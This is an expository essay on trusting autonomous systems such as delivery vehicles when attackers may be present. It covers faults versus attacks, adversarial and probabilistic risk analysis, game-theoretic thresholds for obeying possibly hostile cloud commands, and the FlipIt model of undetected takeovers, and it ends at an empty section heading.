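# Trusting autonomous systems when an adversary may be present

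## Trust, faults and attacks

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without continuous human control, such as a driverless car, a warehouse robot or a software agent that books travel. These systems depend on sensors, software, networks and people, any of which can fail by accident or because someone made them fail. Research on the two problems developed mostly separately. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, asked how far an operator should depend on imperfect automation, and mostly had accidents in mind. Computer security researchers asked how to build systems that keep working when a capable opponent wants them to fail. A machine that drives on public streets and receives commands by radio faces both problems.

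A driverless vehicle delivers parcels across a city. It works out its position from satellite navigation and checks the result against its cameras and wheel sensors, which measure how far the wheels have turned. A cloud service, which is software on a company's remote servers, sends it routes and commands. A remote operator watches several such vehicles and can take over the driving. The sensors, the cloud service and the operator are all components. A component is any part whose output the vehicle uses, whether that part is a sensor, a program, another robot, an AI agent or a person. If the satellite receiver places the vehicle one street too far east, the vehicle will steer as though it were there unless another component corrects the error.

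### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is willingness to act on the output or behavior of a system or component when being wrong would have bad consequences. The operator trusts the vehicle in the ordinary human sense. Software has no attitudes, so the vehicle's trust in a component describes how its program is designed to use that component. The vehicle trusts its satellite receiver if its program steers by the receiver's position, and trusts it less if the program first requires that position to match the camera data.

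Researchers have not settled on one definition of trust. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, define it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. They define reliance as the behaviour that may follow. Either can easily occur without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, points out that people accept the privacy policies of online services they do not trust because the services are too useful to give up.

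Other researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which makes it an intention rather than an attitude. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) argue that the two definitions fit together. In their model, a person weighs how trustworthy the machine seems against the gains and losses they expect without it, then decides whether to trust it. So a driver can sincerely praise her navigation system and still take her usual road. Willingness is the more useful definition for a vehicle that may be attacked, because an attacker can exploit a good opinion of the vehicle only if someone acts on it.

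Trustworthiness is how much a system or component deserves to be relied on, whatever anyone thinks of it. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, Tate (2021) requires a system to dependably do its job well and avoid doing undesirable things, and the people who work with it to dependably use it correctly. He includes the people because a machine can function exactly as designed and humans may still be unable to work with it. His example is a self-driving car that needs its driver to act decisively after hours of boredom.

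Devitt, borrowing from management research, divides trustworthiness into competence and integrity, where integrity means motives, honesty and character. Integrity seems an odd property to look for in a wheel sensor, and Devitt allows that it may belong to the engineers and companies behind a machine rather than to the machine. Lee and See take a similar view: automation has no intentions of its own, but it embodies those of its designers. When a component is compromised, an attacker controls its output, which then reflects the attacker's intentions instead of the designers'. The component may still be as competent as before. For example, a satellite receiver that picks up an attacker's false signals will compute a wrong position even if it receives and processes signals very well.

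Calibrated trust is trust that matches a system's trustworthiness in a given situation. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley had already named the corresponding behaviours misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is neglecting it. One of Lee and See's examples of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In an example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley found that they often occur because designers set an alarm without considering how rare the condition it detects is.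 An alarm for attacks on delivery vehicles could have the same problem.

One level of trust for the whole vehicle would be hard to calibrate. Lee and See recommend trust that varies from part to part (functional specificity) and from moment to moment (temporal specificity). The operator might depend on the cameras at noon and doubt them in fog. She might depend on the satellite receiver everywhere except near a port with a history of jamming (drowning out a genuine signal so that nobody can receive it). Everyone can see fog, but an attacker who changes the conditions would usually prefer that the operator's trust stay the same.

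### Murphy's computer and Satan's

A fault is a failure nobody intended, such as one caused by wear, a software bug or bad weather. An attack is a failure or false output that someone causes on purpose. In dependable and secure computing, "fault" often also covers deliberate causes such as malicious code. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, lists faults among the threats to both dependability and security. The narrower definition used here separates accidents from deliberate acts.

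Anderson and Needham famously stated this contrast in *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper on why designers so often got cryptographic protocols wrong. Such a protocol is a short exchange of messages, perhaps two to five, in which computers establish whom they are dealing with or agree on a secret key. Even programs this small are hard to get right because the messages cross a network that an opponent may control. That network is in effect the most obstructive computer anyone could build, and its answers may be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

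Anderson and Needham contrast this with the more common task of programming "Murphy's" computer, named after the saying that anything that can go wrong will. Schneier explained the difference in his 2001 foreword to Anderson's textbook, *Security Engineering*. Murphy's computer suffers random errors and mistakes, and engineers know a good deal about writing programs that handle them. Satan's computer has an intelligent opponent inside it who keeps trying to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time.

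In practice, an attack may exploit a fault. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banks and utility meters in which the great majority of security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management. The designers of one prepaid electricity scheme protected the value on each token but not the tariff code. This fault let attackers make fraudulent tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which kept a meter running almost for ever.

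### How an attack differs from a fault

Faults and attacks differ most plainly in timing. The satellite receiver develops a fault when a connector corrodes, regardless of what the vehicle is carrying that day. An attacker can wait until the vehicle is carrying prescription drugs and approaching the turn to an empty yard before spoofing the receiver, which means sending it false signals that pass for genuine ones. If errors fell at random, one wrong position in 10,000 trips would be a respectable record, because on most trips the error would delay the vehicle by only a few minutes. But an attacker can choose a trip on which the same error leads to the loss of the load.

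An attacker can also make several parts fail together. Engineers guard against faults by duplicating parts. Devitt mentions the Boeing 747, which can fly on one of its four engines, and the Space Shuttle, which carried five identical computers, four of them working as a redundant set. If a vehicle's receiver gives a bad position on one trip in 1,000, and its cameras independently do so on one trip in 1,000, both will be wrong on the same trip about once in a million. That figure assumes the failures are independent. Accidents sometimes break this assumption, as when snow covers every camera at once or identical computers share a bug, and an attacker can break it deliberately. Someone with a transmitter and access to the cloud service can spoof the satellite position while sending the vehicle a false map, so that the view from the cameras seems to fit the wrong street. The chance of a joint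 failure is then roughly the chance that this person tries and succeeds, which can't be calculated from the separate failure rates.

Suppose the engineers notice that spoofed positions tend to jump, and program the vehicle to reject any jump of more than 50 metres. A corroded connector keeps producing the same errors, and the new check catches the large ones. An adaptive attacker, who learns how the defence works and changes method, shifts the false position a metre at a time. Satellite television companies faced adaptive attackers. When a customer stopped paying, the broadcaster typically sent the decoder an over-the-air command to disable the customer's card. Anderson and Needham describe how attackers replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked this command. Viewers of another system recorded encrypted programmes and decrypted them later, using a log that someone with a valid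 card had posted on the internet. The attacks cost the industry hundreds of millions of pounds. A test against faults remains informative while the hardware and roads stay much the same, but a test against attackers becomes less informative once they learn what the defence is.

Finally, attackers hide what they do. Many faults are easy to see. For example, a dead camera sends a black picture, and a broken wheel sensor gives a speed of zero while the vehicle is plainly moving. But a forged command to divert around roadworks looks like a genuine one. Anderson and Needham describe a similarly well-hidden fraud against one of Britain's largest banks, whose cash machines, when offline, checked the customer's PIN against an encrypted copy on the card. A criminal changed the account number on his own card to someone else's and typed in his own PIN. The PIN matched the card, so the machine paid out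 from the other person's account. Some faults stay hidden too, as the one aboard the *Royal Majesty* did for a day. But nobody was concealing that fault, and if the crew had learned to spot it, nobody would have found a new way to hide it, as an attacker might.

### What 10,000 clean trips are worth

Suppose the vehicle has made 10,000 trips without a navigation failure. This is strong evidence about faults. If the trips are alike and independent, and each has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of 10,000 clean trips in a row is (1 − *p*)^10,000. If *p* were 1 in 1,000, that chance would be about 1 in 22,000, so a failure rate that high is very hard to believe. Even a rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce such a run only about one time in twenty. The record is still not proof, however. Smithsonian Magazine's *Practicing Safe Software* reports that in 1992 a Space Shuttle computer got stuck on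 a program it had run millions of times before. But each further clean trip lowers the plausible failure rate a little.

Suppose that an attacker has already compromised the cloud service and is waiting for one particular cargo. A record of 10,000 clean trips is then just as likely as it would be with no attacker. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second, so this record is not evidence for or against such an attacker.

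Not every attacker is patient. If half of the attackers who might have compromised the service would have struck by now, the clean record is half as likely with an attacker as without one, and a suspicion of 1 in 100 falls to about 1 in 200. This factor of 2 is much weaker evidence than the factor of 22,000 by which the same trips counted against a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The evidence would be stronger if many of the earlier trips had carried equally tempting cargo. Even then, a patient attacker has a reason to keep the service running perfectly, because a good record persuades the company to send valuable cargo by this vehicle.

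Flawed cryptographic protocols have also had long good records. Denning and Sacco proposed a protocol in 1982, and twelve years passed before anyone noticed that the recipient of a message could use that message to pose as the sender. Needham and Schroeder published a protocol in 1978, and it took seventeen years for anyone to find a flaw in it. Their protocol lets two parties, Alice and Bob, prove their identities by exchanging random numbers in encrypted messages. Alice sends Bob a number that only he can decrypt. Bob returns it with a number of his own, in a message that only Alice can decrypt, and Alice proves her identity by sending Bob's number back.

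Lowe found the flaw in 1995. Suppose Alice starts a session with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie pretends to be Alice and passes her number to Bob. He cannot read Bob's reply, but he can forward it to Alice, who decrypts it and sends Bob's number back to Charlie. Charlie can then use that number to convince Bob that he is Alice. Anderson and Needham compare this to beating a grandmaster at postal chess by playing two of them and relaying their moves to each other. The fix was to put the parties' names inside the messages.

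In *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, Paulson (2022) recalls that Needham was annoyed by this criticism, with some reason. The 1978 paper assumed an intruder who controls the network and can copy, alter or replay anything on it, but not one who takes part under his own name. On that reading, the protocol did what its designers promised, and Lowe tested it against an opponent they had not considered. The delivery vehicle can also face an opponent its designers did not consider. Good encryption on the radio link keeps out a stranger who forges commands, but not a compromised cloud service that sends false commands over the same link with valid signatures. Years without a break-in by strangers would be poor evidence that the service can be trusted.

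### Fallbacks

A fallback is what the system does when it stops relying on its normal mode. The delivery vehicle can stop, drive on without satellite navigation, return to the depot, or hand over to the remote operator. Each of these fallbacks relies on some component, so the question of trust still arises.

To stop safely, the vehicle needs working brakes and cameras that can find a spot out of traffic. To keep driving without satellites, it must measure distance from its last good position, but if spoofing began ten minutes before any check caught it, the last recorded position is false. Returning to the depot requires a map as well as a position. A handover depends on the radio link and on the operator, who sees the street through the vehicle's own cameras. Tate's problem of the bored driver also applies, because an operator who has watched six vehicles all afternoon without incident must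 suddenly understand what is happening to one of them.

When only faults are possible, this dependence is usually tolerable, because a corroded connector in the satellite receiver does not make the brakes or the radio link more likely to fail. An attacker who knows the fallback, however, can prepare for it or set off the alarm to cause it. For example, a thief who cannot spoof the vehicle into the empty yard may instead jam its signals at the gate and wait for it to stop.

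## Estimating the chance of an attack

A thief could jam the delivery vehicle at a gate, spoof it into an empty yard or send it a forged command. The company cannot afford full protection against all three, so it must judge how likely each one is. Engineers have a well-tried method for estimating the chance and consequences of faults, but risk analysts disagree about whether it also works for attacks. They have mostly argued about terrorism, because the US government worked hard to estimate that risk after September 11, 2001.

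### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment began as a way to estimate the risk of accidents in nuclear reactors. Analysts list the events that could start an accident and trace what could follow each one in an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safeguard might work or fail. They estimate a probability for each branch, multiply these along each path to get the chance of each outcome, and weight the outcomes by the harm they would do.

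Suppose the vehicle's satellite receiver gives a badly wrong position on one trip in 1,000, the check against the cameras misses one such error in 20, and an error that gets through costs £2,000 on average. The expected loss is 0.001 × 0.05 × £2,000, or 10 pence a trip. Over 10,000 trips that comes to £1,000, so a better check that costs £5,000 would not pay for itself in that time.

The probabilities often come from records. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) estimates the chance of a fire at a small Spanish company from local fire records. Vitoria's fire brigade had recorded 147 fires over five years among roughly 1,300 industrial buildings, which gives a chance of a little over 2 percent per building per year. The company can publish that figure, or spend money because of it, without causing accidental fires to shift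 to the buildings it has left unprotected.

To apply the method to attacks, analysts multiply the chance that someone attacks, the chance that the attack succeeds, and the consequence if it does. They often call these threat, vulnerability and consequence. If a thief tries to spoof the vehicle on one trip in 5,000, succeeds in 18 percent of attempts and takes a load worth £10,000 each time, the expected loss is 36 pence a trip.

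The 18 percent could easily mislead the company. Spoofing may have a 10 percent chance of success on nine trips out of ten and a 90 percent chance on the tenth, when the route passes the empty yard in fog. The average is 18 percent, but a thief who waits for the tenth trip succeeds 90 percent of the time. If he still strikes once in 5,000 trips, the expected loss is £1.80, five times the first estimate. The formula omits the thief's patience, although the chance of success depends on it as well as on the vehicle.

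### Attackers who do research

The example of the patient thief follows an argument in Brown and Cox's *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They argue that the chance of an attack depends on what the attacker knows, which may include things the defender doesn't know, and even the defender's estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker sees the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work, so he carries out the third. The ranking is then wrong because he saw it. A less confident attacker might instead copy whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking would come true, even one produced at random.

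Secrecy would prevent both of these problems, but it would not stop the attacker from doing his own research. Brown and Cox show why this matters with a hypothetical example. An attacker can carry out one of two plans, A or B. Both sides know at the start that A has a 30 percent chance of success and B has 60 percent. Without any protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or partly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. Protection does not change the chance of success, and the attacker cares only about success.

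If the attacker has to choose on these odds alone, he chooses B. Heavy protection against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while splitting the protection saves an expected 480,000 (0.6 × 800,000), so the defender should concentrate on B.

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60 percent chance that it will, in which case he uses B. Otherwise he turns to A, which still has a 30 percent chance of working. Heavy protection against B saves 540,000 lives, as before, because it does nothing against A. Splitting the protection saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000 lives from plan B and 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 96,000 from plan A, for a total of 576,000. Splitting now saves 36,000 more lives, although the defender's estimates for A and B have not changed.

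Not all research has this effect. If the attacker could learn only that B's chance was really 40 or 80 percent, and A's 25 or 35 percent, he would choose B whatever he found, so the defender should still concentrate on B. The defender therefore needs to ask whether anything the attacker might learn would change his choice. A thief who plans to spoof the delivery vehicle can probably learn a lot, because he can buy the same model of satellite receiver and practise on it at home.

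Records of past attacks can also mislead defenders about which type of attack is more likely to work. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, 46 percent of 1,100 type A attacks succeeded, against 11 percent of 1,011 type B attacks, so the defenses against type A look weaker. But the attackers know that elite members carried out 1,000 of the type A attacks and only 11 of the type B attacks. Elite members succeeded in 50 percent of their type A attacks and in 10 of their 11 type B attacks. Ordinary members succeeded 5 percent of the time with A and 10 percent with B. B is about twice as likely to work for both groups, so if the defender strengthens the protection against A and the attackers switch to B, their success rate will roughly double. The example is a little odd because the elite members mostly chose the method that worked less often, but it shows that a success rate depends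 partly on who chose which attack, and the attackers may choose differently next time.

### The case for estimating anyway

Brown and Cox were responding to *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010), which reviewed the methods then available, including the one that the US Department of Homeland Security used for bioterrorism. Its case was largely practical, because officials have limited money and many ways to spend it, and they ask for analyses that help them choose. Ezell and colleagues regarded expected consequences as "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk, and doubted that any single method would be enough in so new a field. They also argued that every probability, whether of an earthquake or a bomb, depends on what the estimator currently knows. On this view, ignorance about an attacker makes an estimate less certain without changing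 what kind of estimate it is.

A company that buys better cameras instead of better encryption has judged which attacks are more likely, even if nobody wrote down the odds. Writing them down at least lets colleagues challenge them. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, a 2017 book chapter by Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, again puts the practical case first. It opens with a remark by Michael Chertoff, a former head of Homeland Security, that the government has to rank risks by threat, vulnerability and consequence and then spend cost-effectively.

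Ezell and Collins answered Brown and Cox in a letter. They wrote that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work on the scale of real terrorism. They also pointed to a US military project for forecasting political crises, which set standards of 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent precision.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot use knowledge they do not have. They added that one small counterexample can disprove a general claim. On the forecasting project, they quoted an evaluation that found crude models could come close to the standards by more or less assuming that whatever was happening would continue. Such models missed the start and end of every conflict, the events people most want to forecast. They also cited Philip Tetlock's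 research on political experts, whose probability judgments they described as slightly less useful than random guesses.

Brown and Cox seem clearly right that multiplying three separate estimates can give the wrong priorities when an attacker's choice links them. Their evidence against expert judgment is less decisive for a delivery company, because Tetlock studied world politics, and thieves may rob vans often enough to leave a useful record. Ezell and Collins also had a fair point about scale. A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how often it fails in practice or whether another would do better. Brown and Cox recommended simulation, reliability analysis and several kinds of optimisation, which they said would achieve far more for a fraction of the cost. They did not test these methods against the formula on a real budget.

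The two sides also disagree less than their tone suggests. Brown and Cox accept that a defender can model what the attacker might learn. In their main example, a defender who is unsure whether the attacker can test plan B could also assign a probability to that. Splitting the protection saves 480,000 lives plus 96,000 times that probability, so it beats concentrating on B when the probability is above 62.5 percent. The calculation still uses subjective probabilities, but they are now about the attacker's situation rather than directly about his choice.

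### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis applies this idea more widely. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) presents it as an alternative to classical game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Game theorists usually assume that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, or at least that both sides start from the same probabilities about them. But an attacker, such as a thief, has good reason to hide his aims. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender therefore treats those aims as uncertain, works out what the attacker would do under many different assumptions, and uses the results as a forecast.

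Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, give an example with made-up numbers. The US government decides whether to put undercover marshals on flights, and terrorists decide, without knowing the government's choice, whether to attempt a hijacking.

The analyst begins with the government's decision about whether to use marshals, and scores each outcome from 0 to 100. A year with no marshals and no successful hijacking scores 100, and one with marshals and no successful hijacking scores 80, because marshals cost money. A successful hijacking scores 10 without marshals and 0 with them. Marshals cut the chance that an attempt succeeds from 80 percent to 10 percent. The analyst still needs the chance that the terrorists will make an attempt.

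To estimate the chance of an attack, she uses ranges for what the terrorists value and how likely they think they are to succeed. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they belong to a class that can analyse the government's decision. In her estimate, this class values a successful hijacking at between 50 and 100, probably near the top, and staying at home at between 0 and 50, probably near the bottom. It puts its chance of success below 50 percent if there are marshals and above 50 percent if there are not. She gives the second class wider ranges for its values and assumes it thinks marshals are about 75 percent likely.

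A computer then draws one value from each range to create an imaginary attacker and calculates his best choice. One attacker might value success at 90 and staying at home at 20. He thinks there is a 50 percent chance that marshals are present, and puts his chance of success at 20 percent with them and 80 percent without. His overall chance is therefore 50 percent, which makes an attempt worth 45 to him. That is more than the 20 he gets from staying at home, so he attacks. Another attacker might value success at 60 and staying at home at 40, and give himself a 20 percent chance overall. An attempt is worth 12 to him, so he stays at home.

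In 10,000 draws for each class, the first class attacked 84 percent of the time and the second 39 percent. Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives a forecast of 75 percent. The analyst then uses that figure in the government's problem, where using marshals scores 74.0 and using none scores 45.9.

The forecast does not have to be very accurate, because on these scores marshals are the better choice whenever the chance of an attempt is above about 31 percent. An analyst who thought 75 percent was much too high could halve it and still recommend marshals.

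Predicting the attacker's choice also means predicting what he expects the defender to do, which may depend on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on indefinitely. Rios and Rios Insua follow this chain for as long as the analyst has information. At the last step they use an uninformative distribution, such as one that makes every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, and then check whether the advice depends on that choice. The chain may not need to be long. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess.

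The fire estimate from Vitoria comes from a fuller case, based on a real document-management company with 90 computers. Besides fires and viruses, the company faced a competitor who might flood its website with traffic to take its customers. Rios Insua and colleagues simulated the competitor 1,000 times for each level of protection the company could buy. With no protection, the competitor attacked in every run and made at least 18 attempts. With moderate protection, he still attacked in every run, though often with fewer attempts. With the strongest protection, he never attacked. The chance of attack depended on the defence, so a single figure could not have represented the threat. In the same model, a fire alarm shortened fires but did not make them rarer.

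The absence of attacks in 1,000 runs should not reassure the company too much, because the simulation modelled only a competitor who wants customers, can see the protection and calculates his profit. Someone who wanted to embarrass the company might attack anyway. The simulation left out this kind of attacker, just as Needham and Schroeder's analysis of their protocol left out a dishonest participant.

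Errors about the attackers who are in the model matter too. *The Role of Risk Preferences in a Multi-Target Defender-Attacker Resource Allocation Game* (Zhang, Zhuang and Jose, 2017) shows that a defender who wrongly treats an attacker as neutral about risk suffers significantly more expected damage, especially if the attacker likes taking risks. An analyst can widen the ranges to allow for such mistakes. If she is unsure how the attacker reasons, Banks and colleagues suggest giving a probability to each possible style of reasoning, such as one-third to each of three styles ranging from careful calculation to none. But each addition requires more judgments and more computing, and the final percentage can look more precise than the guesses behind it.

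### Preparing for a range of attackers

Sometimes a defender can say which attackers are possible but has no good basis for estimating how likely each one is. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation here. The defender lists all the attack probabilities that fit what she knows. Brown and Cox call this list an uncertainty set. She works out each defence's expected loss under each of these probabilities, then chooses the defence whose largest expected loss is smallest.

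In their example, the uncertainty is about what the attacker can test in advance. The expected deaths are:

| Defence | Attacker can test neither plan | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Partial protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

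The last column assumes that the attacker uses A if both plans would work. The largest figure for partial protection is 144,000, far below the largest figure for either of the other options, so robust optimisation favours splitting the protection. But if the attacker can test neither plan, splitting leads to 60,000 more deaths than concentrating on B.

In the example, better information leads to fewer attacks but more successful ones. An attacker who can test both plans finds that neither works 28 percent of the time, and does not attack. He succeeds the other 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when he has to guess. Brown and Cox suggest that better-informed attackers may be less of a threat because they sometimes decide not to attack, but the higher success rate counts against this. They are more convincing when they argue that a defender who can credibly show that her protection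 works may deter an attacker.

Robust optimisation requires less information than adversarial risk analysis, because the defender needs only the possible probabilities and not a weight for each. The result then depends on which probabilities she includes. If the delivery company leaves out thieves who can test their equipment, it will get the same bad advice as before, but if it includes every attacker it can imagine, the most extreme one will determine the whole budget.

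Worst-case planning does not use attack probabilities. The planner asks what an attacker with given capabilities could do, assumes he will do whatever causes the most damage, and looks for ways to limit the harm. Brown and Cox report that the US military assesses infrastructure this way, by considering how operators would respond to severe disruption. The delivery company might assume that a thief with a transmitter can always spoof the satellite receiver, and so limit the value of the goods on each vehicle. That limit would reduce losses from spoofing, but also from jamming, a corroded connector, and attacks nobody has thought of yet.

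The planner needs to know the attacker's capabilities and how the system behaves when parts of it fail, but not what the attacker wants. Banks and colleagues object to the expense. They criticise game theory for assuming that an opponent will do the most damaging thing possible, when many opponents are less ruthless or less calculating, and the same criticism applies to this kind of planning. The planner also has to decide how much capability to assume. If a thief controls the satellite signals, the cloud service and the remote operator, a vehicle is safe only if it stays in the depot. The company will probably dismiss such a thief as too unlikely, which is itself a rough estimate of probability.

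*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares chance and deliberate risks mathematically and finds that they call for different ways of dividing a budget. It assumes that each unit of spending at a site reduces the damage there by a fixed amount. The best policy against chance is then to concentrate spending on the sites where it does the most good, while the best policy against an adversary is to spread spending to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

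Suppose a company has £12,000 to protect two depots, and each £1,000 spent at a depot reduces the loss from an incident there by £5,000. Without protection, an incident would cost £100,000 at the north depot and £80,000 at the south depot. If the danger is storms, and they hit the north depot twice as often, all the money should go north. But a thief who wanted to do the most damage would then go south, where he could cause a loss of £80,000 rather than £40,000. To protect against him, the company should spend £8,000 in the north and £4,000 in the south, which limits the loss to £60,000 at either depot. The common practice of dividing money in proportion to what is at stake is wrong in both cases, and here it would let the thief cause a loss of about £67,000 in the north.

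*Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) models a defender with several kinds of resource and assumes that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Real thieves often want something narrower. If a thief is after prescription drugs, and a company keeps them all in its north depot, money spent on security in the south will not stop him.

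## Deciding whether to obey a command that may be hostile

The delivery vehicle is driving when the cloud service sends it a command to steer left. The signature is valid, so the command came from the service, but an attacker may have taken over the service. The vehicle can obey, or it can ignore the command and let its onboard controller steer. In *Flip the Cloud*, Pawlick, Farhang and Zhu (2015) worked out when a machine in this position should obey by treating the problem as two linked games. The company and the attacker play one game for control of the service, and whoever controls the service plays the other with the vehicle.

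### The trust threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an attacker controls the service. Let *G* be the gain from obeying a genuine command instead of using the onboard controller, and *L* the loss from obeying a hostile one. On average, obeying pays when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

Pawlick and colleagues use "trust benefit" to mean the left side minus the right side. The rule is equivalent to obeying the command when *p* is below the threshold *G* / (*G* + *L*).

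Suppose a genuine command saves £1 of time and a hostile one causes £99 of damage. The vehicle should then steer for itself if the chance that an attacker controls the service is above 1 percent, even if almost all the commands it ignores are genuine. If a hostile command would cause £9,999 of damage, the threshold falls to 0.01 percent.

The gain from obeying a genuine command depends on how well the vehicle can manage alone. In fog, when its cameras detect little, a genuine command might be worth £11 instead of £1. The threshold then rises to 11/110, or 10 percent, so the vehicle should obey some services in fog that it should ignore on a clear day.

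The company needs to know these amounts to use the rule. If it knows only that a hostile command would cost between £49 and £499, the threshold for a £1 gain could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2 percent. Because an attacker can choose when to act, *L* should be the loss from a false turn with a cyclist alongside, rather than the average loss over all streets. Using this larger loss lowers the threshold.

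### Mild and extreme commands

A vehicle should not use the same threshold for obeying a small steering correction and a violent swerve. Pawlick and colleagues sort commands by how far they differ from what the onboard controller would do at that moment. If the controller would turn the wheels 2 degrees left and the limit is a 2-degree difference, a command from the service to turn 3 degrees left is low-risk because it differs by 1 degree. A command to turn 20 degrees right differs by 22 degrees and is high-risk.

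The vehicle then applies the rule to each kind of command separately. Suppose obeying a genuine command of either kind gains £1, while obeying a hostile one costs £9 if it is low-risk and £99 if it is high-risk. The thresholds are then 10 percent and 1 percent, so when *p* is 5 percent, the vehicle should obey low-risk commands and ignore high-risk ones.

This sorting measures disagreement, which is not quite the same as danger. The service is most useful when it has information the vehicle lacks, such as a report of a collapsed road around the corner, and such a genuine warning may well produce an extreme command. A mild command can still do harm if the vehicle is already close to a kerb.

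An extreme command may also be evidence about who sent it. Suppose an attacker controls the service 1 percent of the time and would make half his commands extreme, while 2 percent of genuine commands are extreme. Out of 10,000 commands, about 50 would be extreme and hostile and 198 extreme and genuine. An extreme command would then have about a 20 percent chance of being hostile, compared with 1 percent for commands overall.

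But an attacker who knows this will change what he sends. Game theorists call this a signalling game, in which a sender knows something the receiver does not, and the receiver has to act on the sender's message. If only attackers sent extreme commands, vehicles would ignore them, and attackers would do better by sending mild ones. The usual result is a pooling equilibrium, in which the attacker and the genuine service send the same kind of command and neither gains by switching. The vehicle then can't learn anything about the sender from the kind of command, so it has to rely on its original estimate of *p*.

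In Pawlick and colleagues' numerical example, both senders use extreme commands while *p* is low, and the vehicle obeys. Once *p* is too high for obeying extreme commands to be worthwhile, both senders switch to mild ones, and the vehicle obeys those. The example favours trust because its payoffs make obeying a mild command worthwhile even when an attacker sends it. If each hostile mild command instead caused a £9 loss, the vehicle would obey no commands once *p* passed 10 percent.

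### FlipIt

The company still needs a value for *p*. It could use adversarial risk analysis, but Pawlick and colleagues take the value from FlipIt, a game that van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) designed to study break-ins that the victim does not notice. Each player has a button. Pressing it uses resources and always gives that player control, but neither player can see when the other presses. A press represents either a break-in by the attacker or a reset by the company, such as changing the cryptographic keys or reinstalling the software.

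Suppose the company resets the service four times a month at equal intervals, and the attacker breaks in once a month without knowing when the resets fall. On average he breaks in halfway between two resets, so he keeps control for half of one interval, which is an eighth of a month. He therefore controls the service 12.5 percent of the time. If the attacker makes *f*<sub>A</sub> moves a month and the defender *f*<sub>D</sub>, and the defender moves at least as often, then

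*p* = *f*<sub>A</sub> / (2*f*<sub>D</sub>)

If the attacker moves more often than the defender, he has control for a fraction 1 − *f*<sub>D</sub> / (2*f*<sub>A</sub>) of the time, where *f*<sub>D</sub> and *f*<sub>A</sub> are the rates at which the defender and attacker move. With four break-ins and one reset a month, he would have control 87.5 percent of the time.

A share of 12.5 percent is far too high for a vehicle with a threshold of 1 percent. If the attacker kept to one break-in a month, the company would need 50 resets a month, or one about every 14 hours, to bring his share down to 1 percent. But he might attack more often, and 12 or 13 break-ins a month would restore his old share. Or he might give up, because each break-in would now give him about seven hours of control instead of nearly four days. Van Dijk and colleagues show that he should stop attacking if the control he can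 expect from a break-in is worth less to him than the resources it takes. They therefore advise defenders to make resets easy, for example by running services on virtual machines, simulated computers that an administrator can quickly rebuild from a clean copy.

Regular resets work badly against an attacker who learns the timetable. If the company resets the service at midnight every Sunday, he can break in at five past and keep control for nearly the whole week. Van Dijk and colleagues found that a defender can remove this advantage by making a reset equally likely at every moment, however recent the last one was. But random resets work less well than regular ones against an attacker who doesn't know the timetable. If he breaks in once a month and the company makes an average of four random resets a month, he has control about 25 percent of the time. That is twice his share under regular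 resets, because he is more likely to land in a long gap than a short one.

Using this share as the vehicle's *p* has two problems. First, the company may not know how often attackers break in, because changing a stolen password does not reveal that it was stolen. The number of break-ins it has discovered is only a minimum. Second, the share is an average over time. One percent of a month is about seven hours, and a patient thief can time those hours to coincide with a valuable delivery, so *p* for that trip is much higher than 1 percent. The original game gives every hour of control the same value. *FlipDyn* (2022) extends the game to physical systems in which the stakes change as the system moves, which is closer to the vehicle's situation.

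### How the two games determine each other

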